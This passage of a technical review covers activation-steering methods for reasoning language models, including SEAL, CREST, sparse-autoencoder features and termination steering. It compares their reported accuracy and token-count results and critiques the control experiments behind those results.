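Most of these edits need access to the attention weights. A straightforward implementation of attention computes the full grid of weights for each head, but the grid grows with the square of the text's length. For 32,768 tokens, one head's grid has about a billion cells and takes up 2 gigabytes at 16 bits per cell. Fast implementations such as FlashAttention avoid storing this grid by using a fused kernel, a single GPU program that combines several operations. It computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted average of the value vectors in small blocks, and keeps only the final result. The full grid of weights is therefore never in memory to be multiplied by γ. Han and colleagues had this problem with a rival method, ACT, which needs the whole grid to find sinks. They could test it only on Llama-3.1-8B, the one model in their main comparison that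 used the slower implementation.

One solution is to change the scores instead. Multiplying a weight by γ before renormalisation is the same as adding ln γ to its score, so a kernel that lets the user add a number to each score can reproduce ZeroTuning exactly. For example, halving the first token's weight means subtracting 0.69 from its score. Nguyen and colleagues apply their bonus in the same way, by adding it to the mask that normally stops tokens from attending to later ones.

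Han and colleagues' solution is to scale the query or key vectors before they enter the kernel. Multiplying the first token's key by γ multiplies its score s₀ by γ, so the token's weight before normalisation changes from exp(s₀) to exp(γs₀), rather than to γ exp(s₀). If s₀ is 4, halving the key lowers the score to 2 and divides this weight by e², about 7.4. If s₀ is negative, halving the key raises the weight. The same key factor therefore has different effects on different heads, and on different tokens read by the same head's queries, so a value of γ found for attention weights can't simply be reused for keys. In experiments on four tasks, Han and colleagues found that scaling keys followed similar trends to scaling weights within a moderate range, but that accuracy dropped sharply outside it.

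Changing keys has another drawback in many recent models, because several heads share the same keys. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys, so changing one key affects four heads unless the program makes separate copies. Each head has its own queries, but scaling a query by γ multiplies the scores of all the tokens the head attends to, not just the first token's score. This is the same as changing the attention temperature to 1/γ.

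Attention temperature is the easiest of these edits to combine with fast inference software. The attention kernel already divides every score by √d, so Yu and colleagues only had to change √d to τ√d, one line of code per layer. They ran their experiments in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models quickly.

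## How do activation interventions redirect the chain of thought?

Activation edits can make a model take more or fewer reasoning steps of a certain kind, but researchers first need a direction that corresponds to that kind of step. For a trait such as sycophancy, Panickssery and colleagues could find the direction from hundreds of pairs of contrasting answers. Reflection in the middle of a long solution is harder to switch on and off with a prompt, so most methods for large reasoning models take their examples from chains of thought the model has written.

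### Averaging over thinking steps

The usual way to build the vector is the difference of means:

1. Run the model on a set of problems and split each chain of thought into thinking steps, usually at blank lines.
2. Label each step, for example as reflective or not, using a list of keywords or another language model.
3. Record an activation for each step at one layer, and average the activations within each class.
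4. Subtract one average from the other.

Suppose activations average (5, 3) over the reflective steps and (5, 1) over the other steps. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (0, 2), which drops the 5 that both classes share and keeps the direction in which they differ. It also keeps accidental differences, so if most of the reflective steps came from geometry problems, the vector would point partly towards geometry.

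In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built vectors like this for distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 tasks in ten categories, from mathematical logic to lateral thinking, and GPT-4o to label the behaviours in the models' chains of thought. On 100 of the tasks, five distilled reasoning models wrote 27.6 sentences on average, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. The reasoning models also used a larger share of their sentences to backtrack (drop an approach and try another), express uncertainty and test examples.

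Venhoff and colleagues build their vectors slightly differently from the list above. They subtract the average over the whole dataset, not just over the steps without the behaviour. They also include the token just before each labelled passage, since the model may already be turning towards the behaviour there. They then rescale each vector to the length of the layer's average activation, so that vectors for different behaviours have comparable sizes.

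The chosen layer was the one where adding the vector just before a labelled passage had the largest estimated effect on the model's next-token probabilities, excluding early layers that mostly encode which token is present. For backtracking, this was layer 12 in the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, layer 17 in the Qwen model with 1.5 billion, and layer 29 in the Qwen model with 14 billion.

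In tests on 50 new tasks, adding a vector increased the share of tokens that showed behaviours such as backtracking and uncertainty, and subtracting it reduced that share. This is good evidence that the vectors affect what the model writes, but the experiment did not measure accuracy.

### SEAL: less reflection, fewer changes of approach

*SEAL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same construction to improve accuracy. It sorts thinking steps into execution (working through the problem), reflection (checking earlier work) and transition (switching to another approach). On MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote more steps of all three types when it got a problem wrong than when it got one of the same difficulty level right. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that too much reflection and switching does harm. But the extra steps could also be a result of struggling with harder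 problems, because the five difficulty levels are broad and a model that can't solve a problem has more reason to keep checking and switching.

SEAL builds its vector from the model's solutions to 1,000 problems in the MATH training set. Keywords such as "Alternatively" identify the reflection and transition steps, and every step without a keyword counts as execution. The vector is

S = mean(execution) − mean(reflection and transition)

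with each activation taken at the blank line that opens the step. During generation, SEAL adds αS at every blank line, where the model is about to start a new step. The default strength is α = 1.0. Chen and colleagues apply it at layer 20 in the two distilled DeepSeek models and at layer 55 in QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. The table shows accuracy in percent and average tokens per answer, before and after steering. LiveCodeBench is a set of 400 Python programming problems.

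| Model | MATH-500 | Tokens | GSM8K | Tokens | LiveCodeBench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0 → 78.0 | 4,526 → 3,154 | 74.1 → 82.0 | 2,015 → 999 | 18.5 → 28.5 | 8,205 → 6,923 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.8 → 89.4 | 3,389 → 2,661 | 88.0 → 88.4 | 1,142 → 811 | 44.5 → 51.7 | 6,856 → 5,974 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 90.4 → 91.0 | 2,113 → 1,716 | 95.4 → 95.7 | 698 → 525 | 62.5 → 63.5 | 6,016 → 5,309 |

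Answers became shorter and accuracy rose in every case, even on programming problems, though the vector came from mathematics. The accuracy gains were large for the smallest model but at most one point for the largest. However, on the harder MATH-500 problems (levels 4 and 5), QwQ's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.5%.

A simpler method, lowering the logits of words such as "wait" and "alternatively", achieved most of SEAL's gain on MATH-500 with the smallest model, raising its score from 67.0% to 76.6%. SEAL's advantage was clearer on LiveCodeBench, where the 7-billion-parameter model scored 51.7% with SEAL and 46.3% with the logit penalty.

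### Most keyword matches are unreliable

SEAL's vector depends on keywords correctly identifying where the model turns to reflection. Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested how well the keywords do this in *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 100 MATH training problems and found 541 steps that the keywords marked as reflection or transition. They then cut the text off just before each step and had the model continue from there ten times, for up to 128 tokens each time.

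In 292 of the 541 cases, none of the ten continuations contained a reflection or transition step. Only 36 cases (6.7%) had one in at least eight of the ten, and on average 16.7% of continuations contained one. The steering vector comes from the activation at the start of the step. If the model was unlikely to reflect at that point, the activation may carry little sign of reflection, even if the step that followed was reflective.

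Zhuang and colleagues describe the activation at the start of step b as

h_b = z_b δ + μ(c_b) + ε_b

Here δ is the direction that represents reflection, and z_b is 1 if the model is committed to reflecting and 0 if not. The term μ(c_b) depends on the context, and ε_b is random noise. The probability that z_b is 1 is p_b, and the average of p_b is p̄. If subtracting the execution average cancels the context terms, the expected steering vector is p̄δ. With p̄ at 0.167, the vector contains about a sixth of the possible signal. Rescaling it to a standard length doesn't help, because that enlarges the noise by the same factor.

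Stability filtering addresses this by using only the 36 steps that reappeared in at least eight continuations. Their average rate is about 0.9, so each contributes about 5.4 times as much signal. But averaging 36 activations instead of 541 makes the random noise about 3.9 times larger (the square root of 541/36), so by this model the signal-to-noise ratio should improve by a factor of only about 1.4.

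A control experiment also suggests that noise is not the main problem. Zhuang and colleagues built five vectors, each from 36 randomly chosen steps, and these averaged 42.5% on MATH-500 with answers limited to 1,024 tokens. SEAL's vector, built from all 541 steps, scored 42.6%. If random noise were limiting SEAL's accuracy, using so many fewer steps should have lowered the score. The filtered vector scored 49.6%, so the choice of steps matters. The unstable steps may pull the vector in a consistently different direction, rather than just adding noise.

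### Removing the content of the questions

The second part of Zhuang and colleagues' method deals with context terms that don't cancel. Reflection tends to occur at difficult points in a solution and execution during routine calculation, so the difference between them may still carry information about the problem's subject or difficulty.

To remove some of it, they run the model on the text of each question alone and average the activations at layer 20. A singular value decomposition then finds the four directions along which the questions differ most. If the columns of V are these four directions, the method subtracts the part of the steering vector d that lies along them:

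d⊥ = d − V(Vᵀd)

One test of whether the four directions carry content was to train a classifier to identify which of seven areas of mathematics a question came from. The classifier was right 65% of the time with the full activation, 39% with only the part along the four directions and 25% with only the rest, compared with 14% for guessing. The four directions therefore hold much of the information about the area of mathematics, but not all of it.

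Content removal matters much less than filtering. With the 1,024-token limit, the model scored 18.2% without steering and 42.6% with SEAL. Adding only content removal to SEAL raised the score to 44.2%, adding only filtering raised it to 49.6%, and adding both raised it to 50.4%, or four more problems solved than with filtering alone.

### What α = −100 does, and where it works

Zhuang and colleagues' vector points from execution towards reflection, so they use a negative α to reduce reflection. They scale the vector to length 1, so α = −100 moves the activation by 100 units. SEAL's α = 1.0 moves it by the length of S, so the two α values can't be compared directly. Like SEAL, the method steers at the blank lines between steps. It uses layer 20 of the model's 28.

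The main test used MATH-500 with answers limited to 4,096 tokens, and the model always chose its most probable next token. Zhuang and colleagues also applied the same vectors unchanged to Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B and DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which other developers made by further training the same distilled DeepSeek model. The last two columns compare no steering with the full method.

| Model | No steering | SEAL | Filtering and content removal | Words per answer | Reflection keywords per answer |
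|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 | 1,547 → 1,008 | 39.1 → 10.7 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2 | 76.6 | 81.6 | 1,660 → 1,147 | 76.9 → 39.8 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6 | 75.2 | 81.2 | 1,323 → 1,016 | 35.1 → 14.5 |

The full method beat SEAL by 5 or 6 points on all three models, so the improvement isn't specific to the model that supplied the vector. But the three models share an architecture and most of their training, so these results give little reason to expect the vector to work on a less closely related model. All three results also come from the same benchmark.

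Zhuang and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that reflection is hard to control through prompts. Asking the original model to "use less reflection" raised its score from 60.8% to 67.2%, about a third of the gain from their steering method. A steering vector built by comparing activations with and without that request raised the score by only 0.2 points.

Another weakness is how Zhuang and colleagues chose their settings. They say they chose α on held-out data, but the comparisons of strengths they report use MATH-500 itself. They also chose the threshold of eight out of ten on MATH-500. The reported scores may therefore be a little too high for new problems. However, accuracy rose from 26.0% at −20 to 36.6% at −50 and 50.4% at −100, the strongest negative value they tried, so a value beyond −100 might have done even better.

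### CREST: finding heads linked to non-linear reasoning

SEAL and its filtered version edit the whole residual stream at one layer. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents CREST (Cognitive Reasoning Steering at Test-time), which edits the outputs of individual attention heads across many layers.

CREST first splits the model's solutions into steps at blank lines. It uses ten keywords and phrases, such as "Wait" and "another approach", to label steps as non-linear, and labels the rest as linear. For every attention head, it trains a probe to predict the label from the head's output at the end of the step. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the probes for some heads were more than 85% accurate. These heads, called "cognitive heads", were more common in the later layers. Probes trained on randomly chosen tokens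 did no better than chance.

A probe can succeed on a head that has no influence on the reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues also tested the heads by steering them. In the 7% of heads with the best probes, they subtracted a multiple of each head's average output over non-linear steps. Changing the multiple changed the number of non-linear steps on 100 MATH-500 problems. The same edit to the 7% of heads with the worst probes had little effect. On one problem, steering shortened a 17-step solution to 12 steps or lengthened it to 45, with the correct answer each time.

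### Building and cleaning the head vectors

Each head's vector v is its average output over the non-linear steps. Unlike SEAL, CREST doesn't subtract the average over the other steps, so v also includes output common to both kinds of step.

CREST then tries to clean the vector with a low-rank projection. It adds up the outputs of all the heads in a layer and computes the covariance matrix of the result over many steps. The matrix's main eigenvectors are the directions in which the layer's output varies most. If the columns of Qₙ are the top n eigenvectors, the cleaned vector is

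v̂ = QₙQₙᵀv

This projection keeps the part of v that lies in those directions and discards the rest as noise. All heads in a layer use the same directions so that their vectors remain comparable. The projection may also remove some of the output common to both kinds of step, because the covariance measures only variation around the average.

### Removing a direction instead of subtracting it

In its final form, CREST doesn't subtract αv. After each thinking step, it removes the part of the head's output x that lies along the vector, then restores the original length. If v now stands for the cleaned vector, scaled to length 1, the edit is

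x′ = x − (x · v)v,  x̂ = x′ ‖x‖ / ‖x′‖

If x = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (1, 0), then subtracting 2v from x gives (1, 4). This vector still has a component along v, and its length has dropped to about 4.1. Removing the whole component along v from x instead gives (0, 4), and rescaling that to the original length gives (0, 5).

Subtraction shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas removal always brings the component along v to zero. If x is (1, 4), subtracting 2v overshoots and gives (−1, 4), while removal gives about (0, 4.1). If x is (−3, 4), it already points away from v. Subtraction pushes it further, to (−5, 4), but removal moves it to (0, 5), which increases the amount of v.

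Zhang and colleagues chose removal to avoid tuning a strength for each model. Keeping the activations' length fixed also prevents the edit from making them unusually large or small. This leaves one setting, the number of heads to steer. They tried several values on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 with the two smallest distilled models. Steering the best 38% of heads worked well for both, so they used that share for every model and task. The test results include those AIME problems, so scores on them are not fully independent of the tuning.

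The released code doesn't entirely match this description. The example settings in Together AI's *CREST* repository steer 512 of the 1,536 heads in Qwen3-30B, include a steering coefficient of −4, and use a mode that steers selectively, depending on the activation. Someone using the code may therefore still have to set the steering strength.

### CREST's accuracy and token counts

Zhang and colleagues tested CREST at a sampling temperature of 0.6, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens. The table lists accuracy in percent and average tokens per answer, without and with CREST. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model from OpenAI. In Calendar Planning, models schedule meetings.

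| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 84.0 → 84.8 | 5,497 → 4,106 |
| | AMC 2023 | 72.5 → 90.0 | 8,951 → 5,584 |
| | AIME 2022–24 | 17.8 → 20.0 | 17,034 → 13,388 |
| | AIME 2025 | 20.0 → 30.0 | 15,974 → 11,101 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 91.6 → 92.4 | 4,020 → 2,661 |
| | AMC 2023 | 87.5 → 92.5 | 5,912 → 3,937 |
| | AIME 2022–24 | 44.4 → 44.4 | 13,709 → 9,488 |
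| | AIME 2025 | 43.3 → 43.3 | 12,139 → 8,083 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2022–24 | 64.0 → 64.0 | 11,465 → 9,730 |
| | AIME 2025 | 57.7 → 61.0 | 12,747 → 10,274 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 56.3 → 59.3 | 10,830 → 9,541 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 32.3 → 40.9 | 7,600 → 6,627 |
| | Calendar Planning | 77.1 → 78.7 | 3,145 → 2,507 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2022–24 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 22,207 → 20,455 |
| | AIME 2025 | 50.0 → 56.7 | 22,930 → 17,665 |
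| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2022–24 | 78.0 → 78.0 | 15,292 → 13,973 |
| | AIME 2025 | 73.3 → 73.3 | 15,936 → 14,568 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 66.5 → 73.1 | 15,307 → 15,317 |
| | GPQA Diamond | 70.2 → 70.2 | 7,013 → 6,592 |
| | Calendar Planning | 66.2 → 68.1 | 5,869 → 5,767 |

Zhang and colleagues highlight an improvement of up to 17.5%, which is the smallest model's gain on AMC 2023. The median gain over the 20 rows is about 2 points, and in six rows accuracy changed little or not at all. Answer length improved more consistently, with fewer tokens in 19 of the 20 rows and a median reduction of about 20%.

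A gain of 17.5 points on AMC 2023 is only seven problems, and sampling noise alone could give the difference between two single runs a standard deviation of up to 11 points. This gain is also the largest of 20 results, so it is the one most likely to have benefited from luck. The smallest model's gain on AIME 2025 is equally uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues report it as 10 points in one table and 3.3 in another, where the score rises from 17.0% to 20.3%.

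The gain of 8.6 points (17 problems) on GPQA Diamond should also be interpreted cautiously. Without steering, the distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, even though it solved more than half of the AIME problems. As with ZeroTuning on classification tasks, some of the gain may come from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning.

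CREST was not always the most accurate method in these tests. On MATH-500, the smallest model scored 84.8% with CREST and 89.0% with Dynasor, which stops the model early once its provisional answers agree.

SEAL did worse in CREST's tests than in its own paper, even though Zhenyu Zhang was a lead author of both papers. Across the two smallest models and four mathematics benchmarks, SEAL lowered accuracy in six of the eight combinations, left it unchanged in one and raised it in one. The token limit might explain the difference. On MATH-500 with the smallest model, SEAL raised accuracy by 24.4 points in Zhuang and colleagues' tests with a limit of 1,024 tokens and by 12.6 points with 4,096, but lowered it by 2.4 points in CREST's tests with 32,768. SEAL may help partly by shortening traces so that more of them finish within the limit. The comparison isn't exact, because the tests with short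 limits always used the most probable next token, while CREST's tests sampled at random.

### Did CREST's calibration use the test problems?

Zhang and colleagues write that they sampled 500 "training examples from the MATH-500 benchmark" to find the heads and build the vectors. MATH-500 contains only test problems, so they may have used either the whole benchmark or 500 problems from the larger MATH training set.

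The steering vectors probably came from the MATH training set, because the repository's description of the folder that stores them gives "MATH_train" as an example of a dataset name. An overlap is therefore unlikely but still possible, since the name is only an example and may not describe the vectors behind the published results.

An overlap would matter less here than in ordinary training because the calibration uses the model's own solutions and a list of keywords, not the correct answers. The overlap would also affect only the MATH-500 results, where CREST gained just 0.8 points on each of the two models tested.

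### Directions from sparse autoencoders

A vector made by averaging can mix several behaviours, for instance if steps that backtrack also tend to express doubt. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them without labels. It is a small network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large collection:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢfᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each fᵢ is a feature and zᵢ is its amount, which is zero for nearly all features. Any single feature can serve as a steering vector. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the last layers of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B. Each autoencoder has 65,536 features, of which 50 are active at a time.

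Finding the useful features is the hard part. Fang and colleagues first calculated how much each feature raises the logits of words linked to a strategy, such as "another" and "approach" for checking a result in a different way. This narrowed the candidates to 143 for the Llama model and 357 for Qwen. They steered with the remaining features on 50 validation responses and had GPT-4o judge which features increased the intended strategy. For each feature, they lowered the strength from 15 until the text stopped repeating itself.

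On AIME problems, steering with the chosen features increased the intended strategy in 76% of responses, compared with 62% for vectors built with Venhoff and colleagues' method. On GPQA, the figures were 87% and 72%. Boosting the logits of the keywords worked less than half the time on both benchmarks, so the features seem to do more than make the model use certain words.

To test whether this control could improve answers, Fang and colleagues took problems the models had got wrong, added "wait" to the end of the reasoning and steered what came next. A separate network, trained on nearly 5,000 problems, chose which feature to use. The Llama model corrected 33% of its wrong MATH-500 answers, compared with 21% when it kept thinking without steering. On AIME 2025, the figures were 6% and 1%. These are not gains in benchmark accuracy, because the experiment included only problems the models had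 got wrong.

Suppressing a strategy was less successful. When Fang and colleagues subtracted the Llama model's feature for checking results in different ways, such checks fell from an average of 13 to 9 per answer, and answer length fell from about 14,000 to 12,000 tokens. Accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 46.7% to 43.3%. This difference of one problem out of 30 doesn't show that the edit did harm, but the result doesn't support the idea that less checking improves accuracy either.

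In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse autoencoder features linked to reasoning in general. GPT-4.1 wrote two solutions to each of 100 problems, one in words and one in mathematical symbols. Features that differed strongly between the two became candidates for steering, which excluded features common to both, such as those for commas. For models without a sparse autoencoder, they looked for a direction along which the activations of the paired solutions differ most.

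This second version raised the distilled Llama model's scores on four sets of mathematics problems by 3.0 to 5.2 points, and the smallest distilled Qwen model's scores by 1.1 to 4.0. Li, Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings on the same 300 GSM8K problems they used to report scores, so at least the GSM8K result is probably inflated. When they steered with autoencoder features, the answers that were originally shortest became longer. Some of that increase may be chance, because answers picked for being unusually short tend to be longer on a second attempt.

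### Using the way answers read the trace

The methods so far label parts of the chain of thought by their style. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, instead compare whole solutions, using attention from the final answer to the reasoning before it. For each answer token, they average the positions in the chain of thought, weighted by the token's attention to each. In correct solutions, this average position usually moves forward as the model writes the answer, and attention keeps returning to important steps such as the constraints and the conclusion.

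Three people judged 200 GSM8K solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and agreed on 197. Of those, the reading pattern was present in 159 of 171 correct solutions and only 3 of 26 incorrect ones. The pattern is a strong sign of a correct answer, but it may not be the cause, since a clear chain of thought could produce both.

Chen, Liu and colleagues turn the attention pattern into a score and use it to choose examples for difference-of-means vectors. From 875 correct and 875 incorrect solutions, they keep the 80% of correct solutions with the highest scores and the 80% of incorrect ones with the lowest, which leaves 700 of each. They build separate vectors for the reasoning and the final answer, and add each one to the activations while the model generates that part.

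The table compares this with contrastive activation addition, which here uses 700 randomly chosen solutions of each kind and a single vector throughout.

| Model | Benchmark | No steering | Random solutions | Solutions chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| | MATH-500 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GSM8K | 85.8 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
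| | MATH-500 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GSM8K | 91.9 | 92.2 | 93.0 |
| | MATH-500 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 94.8 |

Steering gives small but consistent gains of 0.6 to 2.3 points over no steering. With other ways of building and applying the vector, the largest gain on these two benchmarks was 2.6 points. The score may not explain all of the advantage over random solutions, since using separate vectors for reasoning and answer might also help. On 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the distilled Llama model's score rose from 41.7% to 48.3%, a gain of four problems.

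Unlike SEAL and CREST, this method barely changes the length of the output. The distilled Llama model's average output fell from 5,801 to 5,749 characters on GSM8K and from 10,381 to 10,358 on MATH-500. On GSM8K, the model wrote "wait" 7.6 times per answer instead of 9.4, but used "check" just as often.

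## Why does accuracy rise, when it does?

Chen, Liu and colleagues' vectors and SEAL both raised accuracy, but the vectors barely changed answer length, while SEAL made answers much shorter. Such gains have at least four possible explanations, and each needs its own control experiment.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction carries useful information | Add random vectors of the same length | The extracted vector helps and the random ones don't |
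| Fewer answers hit the token limit | Raise the limit, and report how many answers finish | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| The model changes its style in a way a prompt could produce | Ask for that style in the prompt | The prompt gives most of the gain |
| Chance | Repeat the test with new random seeds and new problems | The gain does not recur |

More than one explanation for a rise in accuracy can be true at once, so one control is rarely enough. For example, a steering direction might carry information about when to stop thinking, and so outperform a random vector, even if the whole gain came from answers that would otherwise have hit the token limit.

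### Random vectors and prompts

A random vector is a good control because it is nearly orthogonal to the extracted one. In Qwen2.5-7B's 3,584-dimensional activation space, the cosine similarity between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.02. But the comparison is fair only if the random vectors get the same search over layers and strengths, because the best of many settings will often beat the baseline by luck, whatever the vector.

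The random-direction control is also harder to interpret when the strength varies with the context. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions rarely worked at a fixed strength, but with context-dependent strengths they were competitive with learned directions on six of 11 tasks, including GSM8K. The gains may therefore come more from choosing when and how strongly to steer than from the direction itself.

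Random noise can even produce a specific change in behaviour. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) compares a backtracking vector with five alternatives, including random noise, the average activation and vectors for other kinds of reasoning step. The backtracking vector had by far the clearest effect, but noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, and the text still made sense. A rise in such words is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents backtracking.

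A prompt can sometimes provide part of a vector's gain. In *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026), the steering vector is the difference between a model's activations on the answer tokens with and without a worked solution before the answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads images as well as text, averaged 66.6% over six benchmarks without steering and 68.3% with the vector. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave nearly half of that gain, with an average of 67.4%. However, a prompt may change the style less than the vector does, so the comparison would be more informative if both changed it by the same amount.

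### Answers that run out of tokens

Benchmarks normally count an unfinished answer as wrong. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems and 20 of its answers hit the token limit. If steering lets half of those 20 finish, and 60% of the newly finished answers are correct, the score rises by

0.10 × 0.60 = 0.06

or 6 points. The model has not reasoned any better on the other 90 problems, and on these ten it may only have reached the end of a solution it was already going to find.

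Readers can detect this kind of gain if the paper reports completion rates. Suppose the unsteered model gets 60 of its 80 finished answers right (75%), and the steered model gets 66 of 90 right (73%). Overall accuracy rises, but accuracy among finished answers falls slightly because the newly finished answers tend to be on harder problems.

The obvious control is to run both the steered and unsteered models with a higher token limit. If the unsteered model was only running out of tokens, its accuracy should then match the steered model's. SEAL's gain on MATH-500 fits this pattern, because it disappeared in tests with a much higher limit. Zhuang and colleagues' main results may have the same explanation, since they used a limit of 4,096 tokens. Such a gain is still useful when answers must be short, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

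### Steering a model to stop

In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026, a different team from the one that developed Attention-Aware Intervention) directly steer a model's tendency to finish. They studied six large reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters after pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero so that it needs fewer resources to run. They steer the models after pruning, without changing the pruned weights.

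Pruned models often reason well but fail to stop. One experiment used MATH-500 problems from the two hardest levels, limited to those that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had solved before pruning. When the share of removed weights increased from 50% to 60%, the share of unfinished answers rose from 3.8% to 16.8%, while the share of finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

On AIME 2025, with half the weights removed, raising the token limit from 16,384 to 65,536 cut the same model's unfinished answers from 42.5% to 12.5% but barely changed its accuracy. With 60% removed, even the number of unfinished answers barely fell, because the model was often repeating itself. Yet 41% of its unfinished MATH-500 answers already contained the correct result, typically 13% of the way through. Raising the limit can therefore fail to reveal that a model found the answer but didn't stop, since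 a model in a loop will use up any number of tokens.

Termination-Guided Activation Steering (TGAS) builds a vector for this failure in three steps:

1. Take correct solutions written by the unpruned model, and cut each one off soon after the correct answer first appears.
2. Have a pruned model continue from the cut many times, and separate the continuations that end from those that hit the limit.
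3. Take the difference of means (finished minus unfinished) at each cut, and average it over all the cuts.

Both groups continue the same text, so differences between problems cancel out. TGAS adds the vector to the residual stream at every token. The table shows its effect on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with a limit of 16,384 tokens and four answers per problem. The last column is accuracy divided by the share of answers that finished.

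| Weights removed | Benchmark | Answers finished (%) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy among finished (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | MATH-500, levels 4–5 | 95.4 → 95.4 | 82.4 → 86.3 | 86 → 90 |
| | AIME 2025 | 63.3 → 70.8 | 35.8 → 42.5 | 57 → 60 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 75.8 → 77.1 | 62.4 → 62.9 | 82 → 82 |
| 60% | MATH-500, levels 4–5 | 80.2 → 88.9 | 67.6 → 72.5 | 84 → 82 |
| | AIME 2025 | 39.2 → 44.2 | 26.7 → 25.8 | 68 → 58 |
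| | LiveCodeBench | 46.6 → 53.7 | 37.6 → 42.9 | 81 → 80 |

With 60% of the weights removed, the gains on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench look like those in the worked example. More answers finish, but the finished ones are no more accurate than before. In the first row, however, accuracy rose by 3.9 points although the share of finished answers didn't change, so a vector built to make the model stop can also improve the answers in some other way.

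Across the three models in the main comparison, TGAS raised the share of finished answers in 16 of 18 cases and lowered it in none. Average accuracy rose by 1.3 to 3.7 points, although many gains on individual benchmarks were within one standard deviation.

A simple baseline can achieve part of the accuracy gain without steering, by cutting the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens and asking for an answer. For the 14-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights removed, this raised average accuracy from 44.0% to 45.7%, compared with 47.1% for TGAS. Another baseline forbids the model from repeating any sequence of 32 tokens. On AIME 2025, it raised the share of finished answers from 39.2% to 70.0%, but accuracy fell from 26.7% to 25.0%, so finishing more answers does not by itself raise accuracy.

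Unpruned models have less to gain from finishing more answers. Before pruning, the same model finished 99% of its MATH-500 answers and 87.5% of its AIME answers within the limit. Finishing the rest could still account for a few points of accuracy gain on a hard benchmark, or many more under a tight limit.

### A sign of correctness that doesn't work as a control

If a model has an internal sign that its reasoning is on track, pushing its activations towards that sign might improve the reasoning. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, using a task called ChainSearch.

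ChainSearch is based on the Countdown numbers puzzle. The player gets six numbers and has to reach a target between 100 and 999 by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number at most once. Suppose the numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target is 425. A model might start with 6 × 75 = 450, which leaves no way to reach 425. It then writes "BACK", which restores the original six numbers, and tries 10 × 50 = 500 followed by 500 − 75 = 425. Finally, it writes the solution as one expression.

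In this puzzle, a program can check after every move whether the target is still reachable, so each step has an exact label, which ordinary mathematics problems rarely provide. Nwadike and colleagues also labelled each trace by whether its final expression was correct.

A transformer with four layers and 3 million parameters solved 71% of 9,000 test puzzles after training from scratch, first on 6.9 million exploratory traces and then on about 808,000 solved puzzles. No target number appeared in both the training and test sets, because puzzles with the same target can have nearly identical solutions.

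The team then looked for correctness directions by training linear probes, taking differences of means between correct and incorrect cases, and using gradient descent to find vectors that made a correct final expression more probable. They searched every attention head, the residual stream and the feed-forward outputs, at several kinds of token.

The probes predicted final-answer correctness better than chance early in the trace, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct trace higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The final figure is less surprising than the early ones, because by then the trace often shows whether the search has reached the target.

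Steering did not work for Nwadike and colleagues, who compared results on the same 256 test puzzles with and without each intervention. In their tests on attention heads, difference-of-means vectors corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 4 right ones. Vectors found by gradient descent corrected 5 and spoiled 3, and probe directions applied to all 22 heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7.

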